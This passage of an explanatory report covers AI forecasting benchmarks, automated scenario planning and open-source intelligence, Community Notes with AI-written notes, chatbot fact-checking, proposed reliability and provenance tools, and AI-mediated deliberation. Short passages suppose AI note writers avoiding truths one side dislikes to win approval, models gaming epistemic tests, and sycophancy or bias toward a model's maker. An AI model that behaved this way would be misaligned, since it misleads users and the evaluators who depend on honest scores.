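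Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison, in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. On a yes-or-no question, the bots' head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. A score of zero is a tie, and a one-point gap means that one side gave the actual outcome about 1% more probability than the other, in relative terms.

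The scores in this table come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The last column shows what each score would mean on a single question where the professionals gave a 60% probability to the actual outcome.

| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' equivalent probability |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 53.6% |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 54.9% |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 50.3% |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 49.1% |
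| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 59.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 59.8% |

The summer result is a statistical tie. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The improvement was sudden, since the bots had shown no clear progress against the professionals in the first four seasons. Individual professionals kept a small lead. Four of the ten beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

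Metaculus reports that in the spring, the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but the bots' wins were often by larger margins. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on yes-or-no and multiple-choice ones, although each group of questions was small.

The other main comparison is ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock. All its questions are about future events, so no system can have read the answers. Some are generated automatically from data series such as share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that AI matched superforecasters on the data questions in May 2026. By July, Cassi ranked above superforecasters on the market questions, which more often need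 judgement about one-off events. However, entrants can see the market price when they answer, so a system can do fairly well by staying close to it.

By about September, superforecasters scored 68.9 on the benchmark's index and the best AI systems scored 68.8, according to Harford. Members of the public scored 62.8 and ordinary language models a little over 61. Even the best humans and AI systems were far below the 100 that a perfect forecaster would score, while a forecaster who always said 50% would score 50. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving a probability of 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that did not, for an average Brier score of about 0.097.

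The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024 and the AI systems answered different questions later, so the institute has to adjust statistically for difficulty. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the result, objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with human performance at a single point in time. The institute accepts that the adjustment grows less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. The Metaculus comparison avoids this problem because both teams answered the same questions in the same season, and it also found them nearly equal.

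Parity came sooner than the institute had expected. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extrapolated from past progress and projected parity in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027.

### Would the skill carry over to an intelligence explosion?

These results concern questions that resolved within weeks or months, in a world that mostly carried on as before. Metaculus's standard instructions for its own bots are to give extra weight to the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". That is good advice for predicting whether a company will list its shares by March, but in an intelligence explosion it would be wrong for many of the most important questions.

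#### Few similar cases

Forecasters have done badly at predicting AI progress, which is the closest available test of how well they could forecast an intelligence explosion. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares predictions with the previous 18 months of events and finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts were less far off. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the rate was $100 billion by July. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance within the year of solving a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, although mathematicians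 may take several years to validate the result.

Specialists also had trouble forecasting. In *Hurtling through 2026*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) recalls that she published forecasts for the year in mid-January, and that by early March one of them already looked clearly too conservative.

These misses are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than their number suggests. If AI improves faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, programming and revenue all fail together, much as the Senate forecasts succeeded together. Some experts told Alexander that they do not think AI forecasts have a special problem. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic output. Even so, nearly all the errors about AI's abilities were underestimates, which would lead a government to prepare too late.

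People who foresaw rapid technical progress often did so by extending trend lines, which does not work for politics. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that their record is much worse on politics, geopolitics and culture, which increasingly determine how AI will turn out. Superforecasters have roughly the opposite record. Predicting whether a government will take control of its leading AI company, for example, needs both kinds of skill, and nobody has a long record of combining them.

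A good overall record can hide such weak spots. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

#### Long waits and rare events

A ten-year forecast can't be scored for ten years, and testing warnings about unlikely disasters takes a lot of data as well as time. Suppose a tool gives 20 different disasters a 5% chance each. On average, one should happen if the tool is well calibrated, and two if the true risk is 10%. But even if the tool is well calibrated, two or more would happen about a quarter of the time, so 20 forecasts aren't enough to tell whether it is underestimating the danger by half. That would take hundreds of forecasts,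 and few governments will face hundreds of comparable threats before they have to act.

#### Forecasts that change the outcome

If the energy minister responds to the 12% forecast by paying for a reserve power station, and the lights stay on, critics may say the warning was false and the money wasted. A forecast can also cause what it predicts, as when customers withdraw their savings after hearing that their bank is likely to fail. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whom Harford quotes, worries about predictions as a form of power, because the surest way to know what someone will do is to make them do it. A company that supplied everyone's forecasts and could also influence events could unfairly protect its record by making its own forecasts come true.

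Ministers usually want to know what would happen if they acted, which calls for a conditional forecast. Around November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional forecasts than at ordinary ones. Experts there told Alexander, who was writing in November 2026, that AI still trailed top superforecasters on conditional forecasts and that they expected it to improve gradually.

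Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead. Say the minister can delay connecting new data centres, and tends to do so when the grid is weak. In a weak winter the chance of power cuts is 30% without a delay and 20% with one. In a strong winter it is 3% without and 2% with. Half of all winters are weak, and the minister orders a delay in 80% of the weak ones and 20% of the strong ones. The conditional forecasts would then be:

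With a delay: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 2% = 16.4%

Without a delay: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 3% = 8.4%

Delays appear to double the risk overall, even though they cut it by a third within each kind of winter. To find the effect of the delay itself, the tool has to compare winters that are alike in every other important way. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which no human team would attempt to work through but an AI system could. At least one company does something similar, but nobody has published a study of how well it works.

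The Forecasting Research Institute is testing AI systems on Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game Civilization. Researchers cannot rerun real events to check a causal forecast, but in Freeciv they can load a saved game, change a single decision and play on many times to measure its effect. Freeciv is much simpler than the world, but the tests may still show how much accuracy a system loses when it moves from ordinary forecasts to conditional and causal ones.

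#### Forecasts that nobody uses

Alexander notes that it is hard to persuade politicians to take forecasts seriously. AI that matches superforecasters does not remove that obstacle, because politicians could already buy superforecasters' forecasts. Getting instant answers may also remove part of the benefit of forecasting. Harford compares such answers to AI-written essays, which spare their supposed authors the work of thinking. Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less politically polarised, presumably because forecasting well takes an open mind. Officials who only read an AI tool's answer would miss this effect. They might do better to write down their own estimates first and then look at where the tool disagrees.

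### Models that have read only the past

Researchers can avoid the long wait by testing a tool on old questions whose answers are already known. But a current model asked to forecast the 2008 financial crisis has already been trained on accounts of it, and telling the model to ignore that information doesn't solve the problem. Answers also leak in through searches, since a web page dated 2007 may contain a paragraph someone added in 2010. Even the choice of question can give the answer away, because people rarely write test questions about crises that never came close to happening.

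Forethought therefore suggests using models trained only on text from before a strict cutoff date. Finnveden's proposal to train a model on its data in date order, described earlier, would produce a series of such models. With a model trained on nothing later than 2005, researchers could ask a thousand questions about the next ten years and score the answers the same day. They could then compare methods, for example by checking whether starting from reference classes helps or makes the model's forecasts adjust too slowly when a trend breaks. They could also test whether a method that works over three months still works over ten years.

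Developers have already tried this with cutoffs far in the past, though Forethought says that implementation details can cause problems. A 1910 novel may come with a modern introduction, and a single misdated document can reveal the result of a war. Earlier periods also left less text, so models trained on it are weaker. A method that helps a weak model may not help a strong one.

Many answers to questions about the 1930s also depend on the same depression and approach of war, so a thousand such questions provide fewer than a thousand independent tests. If researchers try a hundred methods on that decade, the best performer may just happen to suit it. There is also no earlier intelligence explosion to test methods on. A model trained only on text up to 1938 could show whether a method would have given the atomic bomb a reasonable chance, which is about the closest test history offers. These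 models are probably most useful for rejecting bad methods, since a method that fails on every past upheaval is unlikely to cope with a larger one.

### Automated scenario planning

Forecasts estimate how likely an outcome is. Scenario planning explores how different outcomes might come about, so that planners can find options that work in several of them. It usually takes workshops and a lot of expert time.

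Squishy Computer's *Deep Future* describes an AI agent for this work, supported by the Future of Life Foundation. The agent helps its user choose a question and a time frame, searches for forces driving change, and ranks them by impact and uncertainty. It can then cross two of the most uncertain forces to produce four futures. For the energy minister, the four futures might combine high or low demand from data centres with new power stations opening on time or late. The agent describes each future, lists early warning signs and looks for strategies that would work in all four. Its maker says it does several days' analysis in 15 minutes, though not as well as an experienced facilitator.

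Forethought sketches a more ambitious tool, in which the user describes a situation and a possible action. The software identifies the main actors and has language models play them, while another model acts as "game master" and decides the results of their moves. It runs the simulation hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and which events it depended on. The minister could ask what would happen if the government delayed the data centres, and might see the simulated companies threaten to move abroad.

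The percentages from such a system have no track record behind them. Nobody can check a scenario for 2030 until 2030, and even then only one of the hundreds of stories could have come true. A small bias in the game master can also compound. Suppose a crisis requires ten steps, each with a real probability of 80%. The crisis will happen about 11% of the time, but if the game master treats each step as 90% likely, it will occur in about 35% of runs. More runs would reduce the random error in that figure but not the bias.

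Planners can test the system by running it on past situations, ideally with models that do not know the outcomes, or by comparing its short-term results with good forecasts. Without such checks, it is safer to use the scenarios to identify what could happen than to estimate how likely it is.

RAND, an American research organisation, and Metaculus have developed a method that joins scenarios to forecasts, called integrated strategic forecasting. Its five steps bring together subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results:

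1. Agree on the issue, the time frame and whose decisions it should inform.
2. Write scenarios, break each one down into the forces behind it and the signals that would show it was coming, and turn the signals into precise forecasting questions.
3. Arrange the questions in a map that shows which signals and forces they belong to and which matter most.
4. Feed the probabilities and the forecasters' reasons back into the scenarios, and rethink the assumptions when a question resolves in a surprising way.
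5. Brief the decision-makers in time for their planning cycle, then repeat.

The planners keep only questions whose answers could affect a decision. In the energy example, a scenario of winter shortages might produce the question, "Will the new gas plant pass its safety inspection by 1 September?" If forecasters put the chance at 30%, the minister should take the scenario more seriously. The method makes parts of a scenario testable within months. It can't test the whole scenario, because every signal might appear without a shortage following. But it shows planners early when events are moving away from a scenario they had relied on.

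### Automated open-source intelligence

Decision-makers also need to know what is happening now and why. Open-source intelligence (OSINT) is the practice of working this out from public material such as company accounts, satellite images and official records. Investigative journalists and intelligence agencies do it well, but the work is slow and costs money, so most news stories contain little about the motives of the people in them.

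Forethought imagines readers clicking on any reported statement to get an analysis of who gains from it. The software would keep a database of facts and earlier conclusions about people and organisations, compare each news story with it, and summarise the most important points. If a power company warned of blackouts, for example, the software might suggest that the company has seen worrying data, wants a subsidy that parliament will vote on next month, or is trying to delay a competitor's connection to the grid. It would list the evidence for each explanation, such as the company's lobbying records and what it told investors about the same power stations.

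Explanations of why a company did something are harder to score than forecasts, because the company may never reveal its motive. Plausible explanations are easy to generate, and public information may not be enough to tell which one is right. In one of Forethought's examples, a company blames a foreign government for a hack, and the software assigns that explanation a probability of 23% and an insider attack 77%. Unless an investigation settles the matter, no one will learn whether these precise-looking figures were calibrated, but they could still damage an innocent person's reputation.

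The software can build a track record indirectly by attaching predictions to its explanations. For example, if it explains a power company's warnings as mainly an attempt to win a subsidy, it can predict that the warnings will stop after the vote. Developers could also start with subjects where the truth usually comes out, such as how companies behave before they publish their results.

The people being analysed will also adapt. Once they know that software reads every filing, they have more reason to release only what suits them. The tool is therefore weakest where secrecy is greatest, which is often where the public most needs it. Forethought still expects the tool to do more good than harm, because nobody has time to analyse much of the information that is already public, but it is not confident about this.

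### Who gains from better foresight

People could use all three tools against others. If forecasts and scenarios keep improving as users spend more on computing, the richest companies and governments will have the best ones and could use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else. They also have private data to combine with public information.

The Metaculus results suggest that adding bots to a team, a cheap way to improve accuracy, soon stops helping. In the spring, the best bot scored −4.51 against the professionals and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2, but much larger teams did worse. In the summer, the combined forecast of all 274 bots scored −12.08. However, those larger teams included weak bots, so the results do not show how much accuracy a rich buyer could gain by spending more on one excellent system.

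The other danger is that the tools make it easier to scheme. Officers planning a coup could run a thousand simulations to find the order of events that would meet the least resistance, and use open-source analysis to work out which generals feel passed over for promotion. Their opponents could use the same software to look for signs of a plot, but they would have to think to do so, and to watch for every possible plan, while the plotters need only one that works. For this reason, Forethought recommends making the tools widely available. It thinks they will probably do more good than harm, but says this judgement should be kept under review.

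## Tools for checking claims and tracking who is reliable

We can check a forecast by waiting to see what happens, but most public claims are about things that have already happened, so someone has to find the evidence and persuade other people to accept it. Professional fact-checkers can examine only a small share of what people post online, and many people distrust them. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side.

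In Community Notes, which the social network X launched as Birdwatch in January 2021, volunteers write short notes about posts they consider misleading, and other volunteers rate the notes. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. This method is called bridging, and several of the tools that Forethought proposes would extend or add to it.

### How a note gets shown

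Under a simple vote, whichever side had more raters could decide which notes appeared. An early version of Birdwatch recommended notes if at least 84% of their ratings were favourable, and researchers warned that organised groups could abuse it. Wojcik and colleagues replaced it with a model that predicts how each person will rate each note, where 1 means helpful and 0 means not helpful:

Predicted rating = baseline + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

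The baseline measures how readily raters in general call notes helpful, and leniency measures how far one rater departs from that. The last term is positive when the note's slant matches the rater's viewpoint and negative when they clash. The software estimates all these values from past ratings without asking anyone about their politics, but the viewpoint scale closely follows the left-right divide. Only the note's helpfulness, which is the part of its popularity that lenient raters and shared viewpoints can't explain, counts towards whether it is displayed.

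Suppose 80 left-wing raters (viewpoint −1) and 20 right-wing raters (viewpoint +1) judge two notes, and all of them have zero leniency. Note A ridicules a right-wing politician, and 90% of the left but only 10% of the right call it helpful. Note B corrects a statistic, and 70% of each side call it helpful. With a baseline of 0.2, these values fit the ratings:

| Note and raters | Baseline | Helpfulness | Viewpoint term | Predicted rating |
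|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A, left | 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.4 | 0.9 |
| Note A, right | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Note B, both sides | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.7 |

Note A is more popular, with 74 helpful ratings to note B's 70. But if a note needs a helpfulness of 0.4 to be shown, only note B appears.

The model measures agreement rather than truth, so a false note could pass if both sides believe it, and a note that one side rejects will usually fail even if it is true. Displayed notes still seem fairly accurate, at least on some subjects. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the system's developers, cites a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate.

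A note now generally needs at least 10 ratings before X will show it, and it must say that the post is misleading. Contributors can also write notes confirming that a post is accurate, but *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) reports that the public code in August 2026 included a filter that hides all such notes, however well people rate them. X says it plans to lift this restriction. Another filter holds back notes whose early ratings split sharply along political lines, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*.

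Bridging makes it hard for one side to get a note rated Helpful, but a determined group may still be able to make a note lose that status. Columbia Journalism Review describes a Telegram channel that asked its more than 160,000 subscribers to give an unhelpful rating to a note that contradicted the channel's owner. About a day later, the note lost its Helpful status. The magazine's researchers found at least 20 similar appeals by this channel and one other.

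### Few notes, and late ones

When Twitter (now X) tested the system, people who saw notes were significantly less likely to reshare the posts. Miller and colleagues cite later studies that found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared and a 62% reduction in the spread of misleading posts. They also report that notes roughly double the odds that authors delete their posts. However, *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025) reports that the team behind the 62% figure later found no effect on engagement with misinformation.

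Delay could explain some of the conflict. If a post gets 80% of its reposts before the note appears, cutting the remainder by 46% reduces the total by only 9%. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) studied about 30,000 notes on health and found that the median first note came 10.4 hours after the post. Raters took another 7.2 hours to reach a verdict, and 88% of the notes never got enough ratings for one.

Most notes never reach the public. Of the 3,133,544 that contributors had written by 1 October 2026, about 8.5% had Helpful status. The figure rises to about 11% if we exclude notes that X does not display because they confirm a post.

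### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI accounts that write Community Notes. The accounts can't rate notes, so people still decide what appears. An account has to pass automatic checks on 50 trial notes, and its daily limit then depends on how many more of its notes are displayed than rejected. It can write 50 notes a day if the difference is 10% of all the notes it submits, and 500 if the difference is 20%.

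The largest AI writer, Community Writer, belongs to SpaceXAI, the company that runs Community Notes. It predicts which of the posts that users have questioned could receive a successful note. Versions of the company's Grok model then research those posts and write drafts, and other models reject the weaker drafts. After submitting a note, Community Writer tracks its ratings and deletes it if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings.

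AI's share of the displayed notes grew quickly. The newsletter Indicator, which covers online deception, described "a handful of anonymous bots" taking over fact-checking on X.

| Period | AI's share of displayed notes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 5–10% each day, from eight accounts | Columbia Journalism Review |
| September 2025 to March 2026 | 13.9% | R Street Institute |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | 50.3%, from eight accounts | Indicator |
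| June 2026 | 52%, from Community Writer alone | Miller and colleagues |

These notes mostly added to human work. Daily output of displayed notes rose by 86% in a year. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had notes only from AI, and 30% had notes only from people.

It is less clear that AI writes better notes than people do. R Street Institute found that X displayed 18.0% of AI notes and 8.9% of human ones. But the AI accounts chose from posts that users had already flagged. Also, about 18% of the human notes said the post was accurate, and X could not have displayed those. Without them, the human rate would be about 11%.

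Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared AI and human notes more fairly by looking at notes on the same posts. Their AI writer had 13% of its notes displayed, compared with 18% for people, but it had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, at 0.21 compared with 0.18. Raters on the left, centre and right all preferred the AI notes on average, although the advantage was smallest on the right.

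The AI writer did particularly well on health and conspiracy theories, where good sources already exist, and had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content. AI notes rely heavily on other people's reporting, and R Street Institute found that they often cite Reuters, the BBC and professional fact-checkers. During an intelligence explosion, many important claims would be too new for anyone to have investigated, and an AI writer with no reliable source to cite could add little.

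AI writers also correct things that need no correction, sometimes including jokes. Raters called the note unnecessary in 51% of unfavourable ratings of AI notes, compared with 42% for human notes. Because developers train and select AI writers for approval, a writer could also improve its score by avoiding truths that one side dislikes.

In February 2026, X combined the two approaches. Engadget reports in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* that when a contributor requests a note, AI now writes one and revises it as people rate it and suggest changes.

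### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Many people reply to a post with "@grok is this true?" instead of waiting for a note, and X's chatbot answers in public. Wack and Warren studied a sample of these questions from January and February 2026 and found that Grok's median response time was 59 seconds. Of the 29,294 posts people asked about, 84.4% received no note of any kind and only 3.3% had one on display. When a note did appear, it typically came 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

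When Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51% of the questioned posts to be true. Wrongly doubting a true claim may therefore be about as common as wrongly believing a false one, at least among people who ask. Community Notes can't help people who wrongly doubt a true claim. Contributors wrote 2,981 notes confirming questioned posts, and raters marked these notes helpful more often than critical notes, but Community Notes displayed none of them.

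Wack and Warren had to rely on Grok's own judgement of what was true, which is far from perfect. They cite a test on 188 posts in which an older version, Grok-3, agreed with a professional fact-checker 57.9% of the time, almost as often as the professionals agreed with one another (59.3%). An earlier test on 100 posts, described in *@Grok Is This True?*, found a wider gap, with 54.5% agreement for Grok and 64.0% among professionals. Such low agreement between experts limits how much we can learn from either comparison. Grok's answers may also be hard for readers to check, because only 30% named a source or gave a link.

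Other tests suggest that performance depends on how people ask. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, gave six chatbots 2,100 questions based on that day's BBC reporting. The best got over 90% right when choosing from a list of answers, but lost 11–13% when answering in their own words. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims in the news, which the chatbots repeated more than 28% of the time. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* reports that chatbots had trouble with claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact but did better when given selected evidence.

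### Five proposed tools

In December 2025, Forethought published sketches of five tools that would check more kinds of statements in more places. Each would use AI for work that people can already do but rarely have time for.

#### Notes across the web

The first tool would put notes on misleading content anywhere on the internet. AI would write each note and predict whether a large majority of the page's readers would find it helpful. If it predicted they would, the note would appear immediately, and the software would use readers' actual reactions to improve later predictions.

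Forethought estimates that checking one post, including deciding whether it needs a note, might take 1,000 tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for). With a high-quality model, that would cost between $0.01 and $0.10. The token figure is a rough guess that could be off in either direction, though Forethought thinks probably by less than a factor of ten. At 10,000 tokens, the cost would be $0.10 to $1, which is too much for each reader to pay separately but very little for a post with thousands of readers. Images and video would cost more.

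Predicting how people will rate a note is harder. Community Writer already filters posts and drafts for likely success, but only 8% to 10.5% of the posts it annotated from its main feeds in June 2026 ended up displaying one of its notes. Many of its notes failed only because too few people rated them, so it predicts success better than those figures suggest. In R Street Institute's data, 89% of the AI notes that reached a verdict were successful. But nobody knows how people would have rated the rest, which is a reason not to publish notes based on a prediction alone.

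Bridging also needs readers who disagree. On a website where nearly everyone has the same politics, readers may share the mistake that needs correcting.

#### Rhetoric highlighting

Notes usually address serious errors. Rhetoric highlighting would mark smaller problems in anything a person reads, such as loaded language, selective quotation, or a citation that doesn't support the sentence it follows. The software would identify the text's explicit and implied claims, retrieve the relevant parts of any cited work, look for known types of manipulation, and flag the most important problems. Writers could run the same software on their own drafts.

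Forethought's cost estimate assumes that a person takes two minutes to read a page of 20 sentences, and that the software makes five model calls per sentence at 1,000 tokens each:

60 minutes ÷ 2 minutes per page = 30 pages

30 pages × 20 sentences = 600 sentences

600 sentences × 5 calls × 1,000 tokens = 3 million tokens per hour of reading

That would have cost at least $1 an hour at the prices of the time, and perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars, depending on the model. Forethought says five calls per sentence is probably excessive. A publisher could also analyse an article once and share the result with every reader.

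This tool could catch some of the paltering that claim-by-claim checks miss, because it looks at what a passage implies. But it would have to be very accurate. If it wrongly flagged 5% of sentences, a reader would see 30 false alarms an hour and would probably turn it off.

#### Reliability tracking

A reliability tracker would rate public figures and organisations on their past statements. It would collect these statements and sort a sample of them into factual claims, predictions and promises. It would then compare factual claims with primary sources, predictions with events, and promises with later actions. Readers would see a separate score for each type and could look up the evidence. Forethought estimates that assessing one person would cost from a few cents to hundreds of dollars, depending on how many claims the software checks and how thoroughly.

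A tool that tracks how reliable someone is should sample from everything that person says. Wack and Warren found that only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true", because fact-checkers mostly pick claims that look false. A tracker built from these verdicts would make almost every politician look like a liar.

Many claims are too vague to score directly. Forethought suggests averaging the scores of a claim's plausible meanings, weighted by how likely each meaning is. Suppose a minister says that a tax "destroyed jobs". If there is a 60% chance that she meant total employment fell, which is false, and a 40% chance that she meant some firms laid people off, which is true, the claim scores 0.4. But someone has to choose those percentages, and a politician could avoid very low scores by always leaving room for a true reading.

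For contested subjects, Forethought would let users choose which sources to trust, or would mark the claim as controversial. Letting users choose makes the tool acceptable to more people, but each party's supporters could then see a different score for the same politician, who would have less to fear from a bad score.

People could also game the scores by making only dull, safe statements or by deleting their mistakes. To counter this, Forethought suggests keeping separate records of who says interesting things and who deletes old posts. To reduce the risk of lawsuits, it suggests publishing the full method and making clear that the tool only reports the results. That may help, but a tool that rates thousands of named people will sometimes produce false accusations, even if its method is public.

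#### Tests of epistemic virtue

People increasingly rely on AI to check other sources, so Forethought also proposes public tests of whether AI systems are honest, careful and fair. Several could use "flip tests", which change one detail that should not affect the answer. A tester might describe a safety failure at the company that made the model, then change the name to a rival's. If the model called 50 of 100 failures serious when they were attributed to its maker, and 65 of the same 100 when they were attributed to the rival, it would have a 15-point bias toward its maker. To test for sycophancy, the tester would change the user's apparent opinion instead.

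Other tests would score stated probabilities, penalise hedging that obscures the model's best estimate, and check whether answers are thorough enough. A "pedantic mode" test would extract every claim a careful reader could take from an answer and penalise any that are false on some reasonable reading.

A good test could influence how developers train their models even if few users looked at the rankings. But developers may learn to score well without improving what the test is meant to measure. For example, a model could do well in pedantic mode by saying very little, so Forethought would also test thoroughness and sometimes change the testing methods. A model that passed both tests could still mislead people with true statements, so adding Finnveden's quizzes for users would make sense.

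#### Provenance tracing

The most ambitious tool would show where any claim came from. It would break documents into single claims, trace each one through its citations, and estimate how reliable each step was. If twelve articles gave the same figure for job losses and all got it from one company's press release, the reader would see one source instead of twelve. The tool would also detect sources that cite each other in a circle.

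Such a tool could have flagged the AI-generated website that misled ChatGPT about a Georgia voting district. Forethought adds that the tool could give little weight to AI answers that cite no sources, which would encourage developers to make their systems easier to check.

But errors build up along the chain. If the software gets each link right 95% of the time, it will get a whole five-link chain right only 77% of the time. The tool would also be of limited use until it covered many documents, so its builders would get little early feedback. Forethought therefore suggests starting with parts that are useful alone, such as software that checks whether a paper supports the claims people cite it for.

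### Would honesty pay?

Forethought expects the tools to help mainly by changing what people choose to say. It describes two states in which a society can settle. In one, most public statements are honest, so a lie stands out and is worth someone's time to expose. In the other, lying is common, and people keep doing it because nobody is surprised by it or punishes it much.

A simple model shows how detection could move a society from one state to the other. Say a lie gains a politician 10 units of support, and being caught costs 50. If the chance of being caught is p, the expected gain from lying is:

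10 − 50p

This is zero when p is 20%. If fewer lies than that are caught, lying pays. If more are, honesty pays.

Suppose that journalists can expose 30 lies a month. If politicians tell 100 lies a month, each lie has a 30% chance of being exposed, which is high enough that they will tell fewer. If they tell 300, the chance is only 10%, which is too low to deter them. The same journalists can therefore maintain honesty but can't restore it once lying is common. Tools that let them expose 90 lies a month would raise the chance to 30% even when politicians tell 300.

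Community Notes still falls well short of that. Among the questioned posts that Grok judged false, 7.0% displayed a note. With a 7% chance of exposure, a lie that gains the liar 10 is worth telling unless the penalty for being caught is more than about 143. The actual chance of exposure is probably even lower, because someone had already doubted these posts.

False accusations weaken the incentive further, because they also penalize honest people. In the model, the chance of exposing a lie has to be 20 percentage points higher than the chance of wrongly accusing someone who told the truth. For Community Notes, the gap was about 5 points, since 1.6% of the posts that Grok judged true also had critical notes. That comparison is somewhat unfair to Community Notes, because more than a third of the notes added context or corrected details without disputing the main claim.

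The penalty for being caught also depends on the platform. On Facebook, Instagram and Threads, a note doesn't limit who can see a post or how widely people can share it, according to Meta's *Community Notes*. Meta does keep adverts away from posts with notes, but any other penalty has to come from readers.

#### Lies by one's own side

Readers may not penalize a politician they support much for lying. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Brendan Nyhan, Ethan Porter and colleagues showed people corrections of false statements by Donald Trump. The corrections made his supporters' beliefs more accurate but did not change how they felt about him. If half of the people a politician depends on ignore exposed lies, the penalty for an exposed lie falls from 50 to 25, and honesty is the better strategy only when the detection rate exceeds 40%. If 90% ignore them, the penalty is 5, and lying benefits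 the politician even if every lie is caught.

Some direct evidence also suggests that politicians respond to the threat of exposure. Before the 2012 elections, Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent state legislators in nine US states letters warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Legislators who got the warning were less likely to have their accuracy publicly questioned afterwards than those who did not. Few legislators in either group were questioned, so the result rests on a small number of cases.

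Bridging might help here, since supporters may find it harder to dismiss a correction that people on their own side have approved. But such approval is hard to get on political subjects. In R Street Institute's data, X displayed only 5.7% of human notes on politics and 15.8% of AI notes.

#### Do people want accuracy?

A reader who commented on an essay in Forethought's newsletter argues that getting people to care about the truth may be a larger task than helping them find it. On this view, much of what people say about distant events serves to show loyalty to a group, especially when they feel threatened. Someone who repeats a false rumour about a rival party may not mind that it is false. In that case, a tool that points out the error would not address their reason for repeating it.

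The way people use Grok partly supports this view. Wack and Warren cite a count of more than 1.5 million English-language requests for fact-checks from Grok and its rival Perplexity between February and September 2025, so there is clearly some demand. But an AI model that classified their own sample judged 24% of the queries to be rhetorical or not questions. Some users asked only to mock the person who had posted. Users who asked Grok tended to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity tended to be Democrats. *@Grok Is This True?* describes a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which fact-checks by both chatbots made beliefs more accurate, but reactions to Grok's divided along party lines when people knew which model had written them.

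The commenter adds that people fall back on loyalty partly because the truth is hard to find, and that propagandists make this worse by flooding the public with conflicting claims. If so, making claims easier to check could gradually lead more people to want accuracy, as well as help those who already do. This is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

Forethought accepts that most people won't seek out these tools. It suggests building them into websites and browsers people already use, or selling them first to people who lose something when they are wrong. For example, investment firms could buy ratings of how reliable company statements are, and managers could track whose predictions in their organisation come true. Investors who trade on a false statement lose money even if they support the speaker's political party.

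## Tools for deliberation and negotiation

Even with good forecasts and checked facts, people still have to decide what to do. Suppose a company wants to build a data centre outside a town. Residents may want to find out what they agree on, perhaps that the fans must be quiet at night. The council has to decide whether to give permission. If it does, the council and the company have to negotiate how much the company pays towards the local power grid.

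A tool that helps with one of these tasks may be useless for another. Residents can agree about noise without deciding what to do about it, and a fair summary of what the council and the company want does not set a price. Thousands of people have taken part in tests of AI tools for finding agreement, but the tools for bargaining are mostly still early designs.

### The Habermas Machine

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) introduced an AI mediator that collects people's views privately and then proposes a text they might all accept. They called it the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions.

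Groups of about five people spent roughly 15 minutes on each question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

1. Each person privately wrote a short opinion, on average 65 words long.
2. A language model used all the opinions to draft many candidate statements for the group.
3. A second model, trained on the preferences of earlier participants, predicted how each person would rank the candidates.
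4. The software combined these predicted rankings in a simulated election to choose which statements to show the group.
5. People ranked the statements they saw, and each wrote a private critique of the winner.
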